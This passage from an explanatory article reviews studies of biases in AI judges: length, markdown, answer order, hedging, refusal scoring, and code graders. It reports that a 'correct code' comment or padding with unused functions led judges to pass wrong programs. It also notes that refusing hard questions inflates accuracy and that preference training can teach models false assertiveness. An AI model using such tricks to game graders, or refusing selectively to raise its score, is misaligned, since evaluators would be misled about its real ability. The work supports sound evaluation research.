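and for formatting, the formatted and plain versions take the places of the longer and shorter ones. Suppose a judge sees 50 pairs, picks the longer version in 30, the shorter in 10 and calls 10 ties. Then *b* = 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. If a tie counts as half a win, the longer version's win rate is (1 + *b*)/2, or 70%. So if two models give equally good answers and one of them simply writes more, this judge puts the wordier model well ahead. A positive score when the extra words add nothing is known as verbosity bias.

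The order of the answers can distort the score. A judge that always picks the first answer gets +1 if the longer version always comes first, and 0 if it sees each pair in both orders. Order matters most when the answers are closely matched. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), swapping the order of news summaries of nearly equal length reversed one judge's choice on up to 53% of pairs.

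AI judges' verdicts can also change for no visible reason. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send every original prompt twice and subtract the percentage of verdicts that change on repetition alone. If padding changes 10% of verdicts and repetition changes 3%, the effect attributed to padding is 7 percentage points.

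### The repetitive-list test

An early test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list, for example, would become ten items. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

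Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each favoured the padded version of 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so for two. The judges always called a tie between identical answers, so they weren't choosing at random. GPT-4 both wrote the padding and served as a judge. The test counts only wins for the longer version, so unlike a signed score, it can't show whether a judge penalises padding.

### Five judges, padding and markdown

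A 2026 comparison of debiasing methods used signed scores on a larger scale. Its experiments, run between April and June 2025, covered five judges and several sets of matched pairs:

- **Expansion:** 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded one (178 words) that was supposed to add no new facts.
- **Truncation:** 25 pairs, each with a thorough answer (485 words on average) and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer really is better.
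- **Formatting:** 50 pairs with the same content in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and in plain prose.

The first version of the study always put the markdown answer first, which mixed a taste for formatting with a taste for the first position. The revised version adds mirrored copies of the pairs and averages over both orders. It also scores the expansion pairs by actual length, because in 16 of them the "expansion" came out shorter than the original. The results with an ordinary judging prompt were:

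| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer (expansion) | Complete answer chosen (truncation) | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

The judges disagreed about length. With only 50 pairs, the slightly negative scores of Claude and GPT-4o are consistent with no preference, and even Gemini Flash's +0.24 could be partly due to chance. The scores of Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to be explained by chance alone. Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown. By the win-rate formula, Gemini Pro's score of +0.76 means that a model writing in markdown would win 88% of comparisons against an equally good model writing in prose.

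The preference for markdown depended on the topic. Gemini Pro and Claude chose it every time for mathematics, but for creative writing Gemini Pro's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to 0. Headings and lists are arguably more useful in a worked calculation than in a story, so some of this preference could be a reasonable response to readability.

To test that explanation, two people, one of them the study's first author, chose between the markdown and prose versions in 30 pairs. They preferred markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, close to what random choice would produce. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

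Two readers are too few to show what people in general prefer. The judges' percentages also seem to come from the original pairs, in which markdown always came first. That order probably affected Llama's result. Llama chose markdown in 73% of the 30 pairs and prose in 3%, a score of +0.70, but scored only +0.40 on the full set, which used both orders. For the Gemini models, the gap is too large for order to explain most of it.

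### What the debiasing prompts changed

The same study tried nine ways to make judges more reliable. In one, the judge reasons step by step before giving its verdict. Another, the combined method, adds a rubric to the step-by-step prompt, has the judge compare each pair in both orders, and counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. The next table shows how these methods affected the length score and agreement with human labels on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a benchmark on which the worse answer often looks more appealing.

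| Judge | Length bias: ordinary prompt | With reasoning | Combined method | MT-Bench agreement, ordinary → combined | LLMBar agreement, ordinary → combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% |
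| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% |

The combined method brought three of the five judges closer to the human labels on MT-Bench, but it moved four of the five further towards longer answers. This may be because the human votes also favour longer answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple rules based only on the surface form of the two answers reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge can therefore agree more with people while relying more on style, so better agreement with human votes is weak evidence that a debiasing method has removed a style bias.

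Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, but both scores were still high. The combined method lowered Llama's score from +0.40 to +0.35 but raised Claude's to +0.73, so no method reliably removed either bias.

The study's text and tables disagree in several places, and the figures above come from the tables. For example, the text says all five judges lose 3 to 13 points on LLMBar when the answers are also judged in swapped order and conflicting verdicts count as ties. The table shows losses of 1.5 to 11.1 points, only three of them statistically significant. The text also gives the number of improvements that survive correction for multiple tests as two in one place and three in another. None of this affects the main finding about formatting, but small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

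Another option is to tell the judge to ignore length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) added this instruction for four judges that compared answers to scientific questions, and 97% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. Either length had little influence to begin with or the judges couldn't follow the instruction, and this test can't show which. The instruction is easy to add, but it doesn't replace a test with matched pairs.

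### Why a larger study found almost no length bias

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including all five above, and reported a verbosity bias below 0.011 for each. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for expanded answers in the five-judge study, scored 0.0011.

The two numbers measure different things. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict, using the existing MT-Bench answers. Those answers also differ in accuracy, relevance and much else, which can outweigh or cancel a modest preference for length. In an expansion pair, length is meant to be almost the only difference, so even a weak preference can decide the verdict. A judge could therefore have a near-zero correlation on ordinary answers and a high signed score on expansion pairs.

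Norman and colleagues also used a single judging prompt and turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. They warn that their result does not show verbosity bias is solved under other prompts or tasks.

The use of ordinary answers probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Zarei and colleagues also used ordinary, unmatched answers, which were summaries four models wrote of 200 science articles, and found a correlation of about +0.25 for four judges. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a consistent winner, although winners and losers differed in length by only 13 or 14 words on average.

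The correlations Norman and colleagues report are also suspiciously small. If they used all 2,391 of their MT-Bench pairs, two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of around 0.016 by chance, and all 21 judges were below that. These are not 21 independent results, because the judges saw the same answers. Still, something in the calculation, perhaps the way it combined the two answer orders, may have shrunk the correlations. The result is a reason to doubt that length dominates verdicts on MT-Bench, but it shouldn't outweigh direct tests with matched answers.

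### Longer answers often say more

A judge that prefers longer answers may be right to do so. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that split an answer's appeal into two parts, one independent of length and one reflecting how much information the answer contains. In that analysis, longer answers won mainly because they contained more information.

Much of the evidence for verbosity bias could instead reflect judges rewarding more complete answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. But a medical answer twice as long may well cover more of what a patient needs to know.

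Zarei and colleagues had the models rewrite the summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. They interpret this as evidence that the rewriting removed most of the verbosity bias. The same drop would be expected if the longer drafts had won because they included an extra fact, since 13 words are enough to state one and the rewriting would have removed it.

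The truncation pairs address part of this objection. All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer, so they notice missing content. But a judge that merely liked long answers would make the same choice, so the truncation pairs are informative only alongside the expansion pairs. Together they suggest that Gemini Pro and Llama reward length even when it adds little, while Claude and GPT-4o, at least with the ordinary prompt, reward it mostly when it adds content. The truncation test is also easy, because an answer that stops after 40% of its text probably lacks its conclusion, and spotting that takes less skill than comparing two finished answers of different depth.

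The expansion pairs have their own weakness, because it is hard to add words without adding content. Chen and colleagues had a model pad statements of scientific findings with filler that seemed harmless. At least two of the three human readers thought the claim had changed in about two thirds of the first 46 edited statements. The cause was phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence did not show. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, the share fell to 10.9%, but the readers still disagreed about padding so often that the researchers dropped it from their test. In the five-judge study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, and some of them may have been real improvements.

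*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, had people compare the same answers as the judges. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the extra text had been valuable, people would presumably have noticed at least some of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less.

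AI judges can favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, the judges did only slightly better than random guessing. Preferring informative answers may be sensible when the goal is a helpful assistant, but in a test of accuracy it rewards false details that are stated confidently.

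### When one of the answers is wrong

When one answer is right and the other is wrong, a style preference can make the judge choose the wrong one. Researchers test this by giving the wrong answer the more attractive style. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, puts wrong mathematics answers in polished layouts with typeset equations and step headings, and leaves the right answers in plain text.

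Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, took pairs of answers whose correctness can be verified and lengthened the worse one. The judge was Qwen 3 4B, a small model that can either reason before answering or answer directly. Its average consistency score was 73.9 without reasoning and 83.5 with it. Reasoning helped most on a set of hard chat questions, where the score rose from 59.5 to 71.9.

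This seems to contradict the five-judge study, where prompting judges to reason left their preference for longer answers unchanged or increased it. But those judges compared answers of supposedly equal quality, so there was no mistake to find, and a judge that looks hard for a difference may settle on the extra detail. When the longer answer contains an error, reasoning gives the judge a chance to find it. Qwen also learned to reason in training, which may work better than an instruction in the prompt.

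Tests that include wrong answers also show that some models favour short solutions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during training, on school word problems whose correct solution was either concise or padded to at least two or three times that length. The oldest type, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was long and 49.5% when it was short. The other four did better when the correct solution was short. One of them, based on Llama 8B, scored 81.2% with short correct solutions and 56.2% with long ones.

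Code is a particularly good test because running a program can show whether it works. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each of 200 problems in each of five programming languages. The judge saw one solution at a time, with no reference solution, and decided whether it was correct. The researchers then changed the code without changing what it did, for example by replacing variable names with 24 random letters. This renaming made judges more likely to call the code correct in 80% of the cases tested, even though it should make code harder to read.

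They also inserted functions that the program never used. A single one had no consistent effect across judges. To see what more of them would do, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Python solutions with up to eight:

| Unused functions added | Correct code passed | Wrong code passed | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% | 58.1% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
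| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% | 71.3% |

Adding eight unused functions made the code five to six times as long and raised the overall pass rate by 13 points, although exactly half the programs were correct both before and after. The judge's own accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.0%, because the judge passed more correct programs as well as more wrong ones, so checking that accuracy alone would miss most of the effect. In the formula for observed accuracy, the false-positive rate *f* rose from 0.37 to 0.53 and the false-negative rate *n* fell from 0.20 to 0.11, and both changes raise the score.

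Comments in the code had larger effects. The words "correct code" at the top of a Python program raised the share of correct programs that Llama 3.1 70B passed from 49.0% to 83.3%, and the share of wrong ones from 16.5% to 41.9%. A comment that misdescribed the task cut the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o passed from 86.5% to 59.8%, perhaps because the judge treated the comment as evidence of what the program was meant to do.

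Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging the code helped only a little. The average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones, but accuracy on the unaltered code also fell by about 5 points. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much better at programming, so they probably rely less on appearances. Where real tests exist, running the code against them avoids the problem.

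### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges look more stable, but there is still little direct evidence on how length and formatting affect them. Norman and colleagues included models released up to March 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but assessed them only with the correlation measure discussed above.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Changing the format flipped only 2.9% of verdicts, whereas the judges in the five-judge study strongly preferred markdown. However, the test had only 20 format edits, made to short statements with little room for formatting, and the judges applied one narrow criterion instead of choosing the better answer overall. The judges also changed their verdict only about 32% of the time when an edit altered what a statement claimed, so part of their stability may be insensitivity to edits of any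 kind.

Lukassen and colleagues have the most suitable design. For each of 500 questions with a definite answer, they use two responses that both reach it, one clearer and more coherent than the other. A model then pads the worse response in one test and the better one in another. The first test can detect only a bias towards longer answers, so the second is needed to detect a bias against them. In the prompt, they instruct the judge to ignore length.

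They ran these and ten other tests on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and on two from 2024. They also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Changing the verdict when the answers swapped places was a major weakness of earlier judges, but the 2026 language models hardly ever did it. The typed decision models were more biased overall. Each showed a bias in three to eight of the twelve tests, most strongly in response to emotional tone. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, but an evaluator who switches to save money may bring back biases that newer language models had largely lost.

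## Are correct but hedged answers marked down?

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is Canberra. A hedge can leave the answer intact or remove it, as four possible responses show:

| Response | Answer it commits to | Should a grader of correctness accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra. | Canberra | Yes |
| I think it's Canberra. | Canberra | Yes |
| It's either Canberra or Sydney. | None | No |
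| I don't know. | None | No, though many evaluators count it separately from a wrong answer |

If a grader accepted "either Canberra or Sydney" because it contains the right word, a model could raise its score by listing every plausible answer.

Some hedged answers are harder to grade. "It could be Canberra", as an answer to what the capital of Australia is, leaves open that Sydney is just as likely. "I don't know, but maybe Canberra" includes the right city but also a disclaimer of knowledge. Sometimes the hedge is part of the answer, because "it will rain" and "it will probably rain" are different forecasts.

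Evaluators who care about stated confidence can score it separately from correctness. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a judge model to rate how decisive an answer sounds. It chose the judge and prompt by comparing their ratings with human ones, including on 800 texts of various lengths. With two scores, "I think it's Canberra" can get full marks for correctness and a lower mark for decisiveness.

### EMBER: large penalties for strong hedges

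In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a test called EMBER to measure whether judges penalise hedges. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's New Bing, which people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of each answer, one with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", and one with a phrase of confidence, such as "I am certain". The researchers sampled these phrases by frequency from lists of the 20 most common of each type in model outputs. People checked the edits and corrected about 2% of them.

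Five judges graded each version on its own (pointwise), with the reference answer provided. In a separate pairwise test, they chose between a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions, without a reference answer. The table shows how often each judge was right when the correct answer was plain and when it was hedged. The pointwise figures are for GPT-4's correct answers. In the pairwise test, the incorrect response is always plain.

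| Judge | Pointwise: plain answer accepted | Pointwise: hedged answer accepted | Pairwise: plain answer chosen | Pairwise: hedged answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

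Every judge penalised hedges in both tests. The paper's text describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured hedges in pointwise grading, but it seems that this judge's results for correct and incorrect answers are swapped in the main table. The figures above for GPT-4 Turbo come from the separate results for the two question sets and show a penalty of about 3 points. Most judges penalised phrases of confidence much less than hedges. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 91.2% of the correct answers that contained a phrase of confidence.

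Hedging also made GPT-4o stricter with wrong answers. It rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 88.6% when they were hedged. Since 844 of GPT-4's 1,000 answers were correct, these rates imply a score of 81% for the plain versions and 64% for the hedged ones. A model that started to hedge like this would appear to lose 17 points of accuracy even if it got no more questions wrong.

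The penalty also depended on which model wrote the answers. Hedges lowered the rate at which GPT-4o accepted New Bing's correct answers by 6.6 points, about a third of the drop for GPT-4's correct answers.

Hedging can also reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee, Hwang and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, GPT-4o won 22.8%.

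### Were EMBER's hedges only style?

EMBER's hedges are stronger than the phrases people usually think of as hedges. Its list doesn't include "I think" or "probably". "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" make up about a fifth of the list by frequency, and these could reasonably be read as withdrawing the answer. The judging prompt covers only whether the output is correct according to the reference and, unlike SimpleQA's, has no rule for hedges. So a judge that rejected "I don't know, but it's Canberra" under EMBER's prompt was arguably applying a policy that the prompt didn't specify.

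People given the same reference answer didn't mark hedged answers down overall, which suggests that most of GPT-4o's 19-point penalty was a grading error. Three groups of three people each graded a different version of the same 100 answers, and their verdicts were accurate 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. They agreed with one another somewhat less on hedged answers (a kappa of 0.68, against 0.79 on plain ones), so the hedges seem to have made some cases less clear.

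Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. One warned the judge that such phrases might be deceptive, and the other asked it to reason step by step. They report that both made judges more robust. Their tables for Llama 3 70B support this for pairwise grading only:

| Prompt | Pointwise penalty for a hedge | Pairwise penalty for a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 points | 16.5 points |
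| With a warning | 4.3 points | 14.2 points |
| With reasoning | 13.6 points | 7.7 points |

In a pairwise comparison, reasoning may help the judge find the error in the other response, as it did with padded answers. Pointwise grading has no other response, and a judge that reasons at length may just produce more reasoning about the disclaimer. The more obvious thing to try would be to specify in the judge's instructions which hedges to accept, which neither change did.

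### A pilot result that disappeared

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) initially expected to find the same penalty in other languages. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, covers English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and a template turns each answer into an assertive version and a hedged version that uses phrases such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, always receives the reference answer.

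In an 80-item pilot, the judge accepted 95% of the assertive correct answers and 60% of the hedged ones. This 35-point gap comes from only five questions. If the pilot was balanced like the final benchmark, it had 20 correct answers in each style, and the judge accepted 19 assertive ones and 12 hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik read the errors and found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could plausibly have misread them.

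They rewrote the templates in simpler language, added automatic checks and expanded the benchmark to 320 questions, or 5,120 items. The judge then accepted 99.84% of the 1,280 assertive correct answers and 99.92% of the 1,280 hedged correct answers, a difference of one answer in favour of hedging. The ten remaining errors were unrelated to hedging. Seven came from one question whose reference answer was the Moon and whose "incorrect" answer was Luna.

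The questions changed along with the templates, so the two results don't show how much of the pilot's penalty came from bad Hindi and how much from having only five questions. Either way, the pilot would have supported a dramatic and wrong conclusion about this judge. An awkward hedge can change a sentence's meaning or make it hard to follow, so a test with such hedges measures more than hedging. Native speakers should read a sample of the edited answers before anyone interprets the scores.

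EMBER's penalty is unlikely to have the same explanation, because its edits were in English and people had reviewed them. The wording of the hedges is a more likely explanation. "I think it's Canberra" plainly gives an answer, while "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it's Canberra" sounds close to a refusal. But the judges and questions also differed, and nobody has tested both sets of hedges with the same judge.

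### Confidence as a tie-breaker

GPT-4o-mini treated hedges very differently when it compared two answers. Datta and Baitalik asked it which answer was more correct and allowed it to call a tie:

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

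The judge almost never chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. It could also declare a tie, and did so for most pairs of wrong answers. But when both answers were correct, it chose the assertive one 99.7% of the time, even though it had accepted nearly all of the same answers when grading them one at a time.

Using style as a tie-breaker can put the less accurate model ahead, because accurate models produce a lot of ties. Suppose a hedging model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an assertive model gets only 800 of those 950 right and no others. At the rates in the table, the assertive model wins about 802 comparisons and the hedging model about 151, even though the judge picks the correct answer in nearly every comparison where only one is correct. Pointwise grading would put the hedging model 15 points ahead.

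These results come from one small judge with one prompt. The answers were short and built from templates, the judge always had a reference answer, and no humans graded the final set. Datta and Baitalik point out that an assertive answer looks more like the reference, so the judge may have been matching the expected format. It is unclear whether the preference would be nearly as strong for long answers or when the judge has no reference.

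Other judges show a similar difference between the two ways of grading. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models as judges of MT-Bench answers. Another model rewrote the losing answer of each pair in a more assertive tone, with instructions not to change any facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in 35.5% of pairs when they compared the two directly, but in only 9.0% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

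Assertiveness may not have caused all of those switches. Wordier rewrites changed 35.2% of pairwise verdicts and more flattering ones changed 34.9%, rates similar enough to suggest that something common to the rewrites may have contributed. Some of the original answers came from weak 2023 models, so any rewrite by a stronger model might have improved them. A neutral rewrite would have been a useful control.

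In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that deserved equal marks because both followed all the formatting instructions in a prompt. The judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs when they graded each answer separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

### How much weight do judges give to confidence?

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, estimated what drives pairwise verdicts on 50,013 pairs of ordinary responses. They asked 21 open-weight judges which response was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, including hedging and assertiveness. They then fitted a logistic model to each judge's overall choices:

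$$P(\text{prefers A}) \approx \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here *d*<sub>k</sub> is +1 if the judge rates A as having more of attribute *k*, −1 if it rates B as having more, and 0 if it gives no consistent verdict. The weight *w*<sub>k</sub> is the attribute's influence, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The next table gives the average size of some weights, scaled so that the average attribute has a weight of 1. The last column shows how often the response with more of the attribute was the preferred one in the datasets' own labels, which come from people, AI models or benchmark answers.

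| Attribute | Size of weight | Agreement with the datasets' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 78.8% |
| Calibration | 1.94 | 75.2% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 65.2% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 64.9% |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 54.3% |

Correctness has about six times the weight of assertiveness, which ranks 62nd of the 87 attributes, and about seven times the weight of hedging, which ranks 70th. The weights have no sign, so they don't show whether judges reward or punish hedging. They may also understate hedging's influence, because the model divides weight among overlapping attributes, and the list also includes "uncertainty expression", "qualification" and "caution framing".

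The last column describes the labels, not the judges. The preferred response was more often the more assertive of the two, but it was also slightly more often the more hedged. These labels therefore show no sign of a general penalty for hedging. Assertive responses may also have been correct more often, which would explain some of their advantage.

Small weights are compatible with the near-unanimous result in PolyJudge-Uncertain. When two answers are equally correct, *d*<sub>k</sub> for correctness is zero, so its large weight has no effect. If the answers differ in almost nothing else, even a weak preference can decide the verdict, as with length.

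### When separate grading protects a hedged answer

Pointwise grading protects hedged answers best when the judge has a reference answer and only two possible verdicts, because the judge then can't rank the answers it accepts. Even with this set-up, GPT-4o rejected a quarter of the hedged correct answers in EMBER. The prompt therefore also needs to specify which hedges are acceptable, and the evaluator needs to check that the judge follows it.

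Correct but hedged answers are more likely to lose points on a quality scale, because a judge can take off a point for tone. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers to job-interview questions, giving hedged answers an average of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. An interviewer might value confidence, so the lower scores aren't clearly an error, but they would be in a test of knowledge.

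Scores on a scale can also favour hedging. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, edited 96 answers to questions about images. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and added an opening phrase about the visual information and a closing sentence of filler. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited answers slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average.

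That experiment combined hedging with padding, so the verbosity bias discussed earlier could explain the increase. The judges had also flagged more than half of the original answers as containing invented details. If a picture has no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a less serious error than "there is a dog", so a slightly higher score for the hedged answer may even be fair. Still, these judges are much newer than those in EMBER, and the experiment gives no sign that they mark hedges down.

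### What a model can learn from the comparisons

Developers also use judges' preferences to train models. If those preferences followed the pattern in PolyJudge-Uncertain, training would discourage hedging whether or not the model was right. The assertive version of a correct answer nearly always beats the hedged one. When the answer is wrong, the two versions usually tie, but the assertive one still wins about four times as often as it loses. The model would therefore probably learn to sound sure even when it is wrong.

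Some judges favour hedged answers, and models trained on their ratings hedge more. Liang and colleagues examined a public set of training pairs about images, in which GPT-4V's ratings determined which response was labelled as preferred. When the two responses were similar in length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After they trained a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, to favour the preferred responses, it produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one of the three test sets, the share of its responses with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

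The labels in that case came from ratings, so separate grading doesn't make training data safe. When ratings are turned into pairs, a difference of a fraction of a point becomes a win for one response, and the training data may include thousands of such wins. Developers can check for this before training by counting hedges in the preferred and rejected responses, as Liang and colleagues did. For factual questions, they can also leave out pairs in which both answers are correct, since a model can learn only style from them.

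## How should refusals be counted?

A hedged answer still gives a grader something to mark. A refusal does not, so the evaluator has to decide what a missing answer is worth. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. After an update, it gets 720 right and 180 wrong, and refuses the other 100. Write *C* for the number of correct answers, *W* for wrong ones and *R* for refusals:

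| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | *C* / (*C* + *W* + *R*) | 80% | 72% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | *C* / (*C* + *W*) | 80% | 80% |
| Lower bound (every refusal would have been wrong) | *C* / (*C* + *W* + *R*) | 80% | 72% |
| Upper bound (every refusal would have been right) | (*C* + *R*) / (*C* + *W* + *R*) | 80% | 82% |

The bounds cover every score the updated model could have reached by answering all the questions, and the distance between them is the refusal rate. The old score of 80% lies inside them, so the model may have lost no knowledge in the update, or it may have lost enough to lower its score by up to 8 points. We can't tell which from these counts. Either way, someone who needs answers now gets correct ones to 72% of the questions instead of 80%.

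The bounds also limit comparisons between models. If a rival model answers everything and scores 75%, it gives more correct answers than the updated model, but these numbers don't show which model could answer more questions correctly if neither refused.

### When the refused questions are harder

Accuracy over attempted questions looks like a fair compromise, because it neither punishes nor rewards a refusal directly. But as with unreadable answers, the questions it leaves out may differ from the rest. Let *A* be accuracy on attempted questions, *r* the refusal rate, and *q* the accuracy the model would have had on the refused questions. Then

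$$\text{accuracy if the model answered everything} = (1 - r)A + rq$$

This equals *A* only if *q* = *A*, or if there are no refusals. The next table starts from the same model each time, with 800 right and 200 wrong, and changes only which 100 questions it refuses:

| Refused questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, attempted | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (it would get 80 right) | 720 | 180 | 72% | 80% | 72% to 82% |
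| Hard (it would get 20 right) | 780 | 120 | 78% | 86.7% | 78% to 88% |
| Easy (it would get all 100 right) | 700 | 200 | 70% | 77.8% | 70% to 80% |

Refusing hard questions raises the model's accuracy on the questions it attempts by 6.7 points, even though the model has learned nothing. A model that answered only the one question it was surest of would probably score 100%. Refusals for safety reasons can lower this accuracy, since a model may refuse an easy chemistry question because it mentions explosives.

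One remedy is to compare models only on questions they all attempted. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. They measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, as closeness to the average answer of people in each country. One model, OLMo-3 32B, refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after its first stage of fine-tuning and 35.7% after its last. Over the same stages, its accuracy on the sensitive questions it answered rose from 0.599 to 0.667.

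That rise could have come from the model refusing the questions it was worst at. To test this on the smaller 7B model, Zahraei and colleagues scored only the questions that all four versions, from the base model to the final one, had answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference training, so selective refusal doesn't explain the whole improvement. But this control doesn't measure accuracy on questions that any version refused, and the shared set can become small when many versions are compared.

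### Why three benchmarks use different policies

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) test models on 12,484 questions from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions and count every refusal as wrong. They do this so that every model's score has the same denominator and no model can raise its score by abstaining on difficult questions. They add that a licensing exam measures correct answers, not the ability to choose which questions to answer. Unreadable answers, server errors and missing outputs also count as wrong, although a server error is not really the model's fault.

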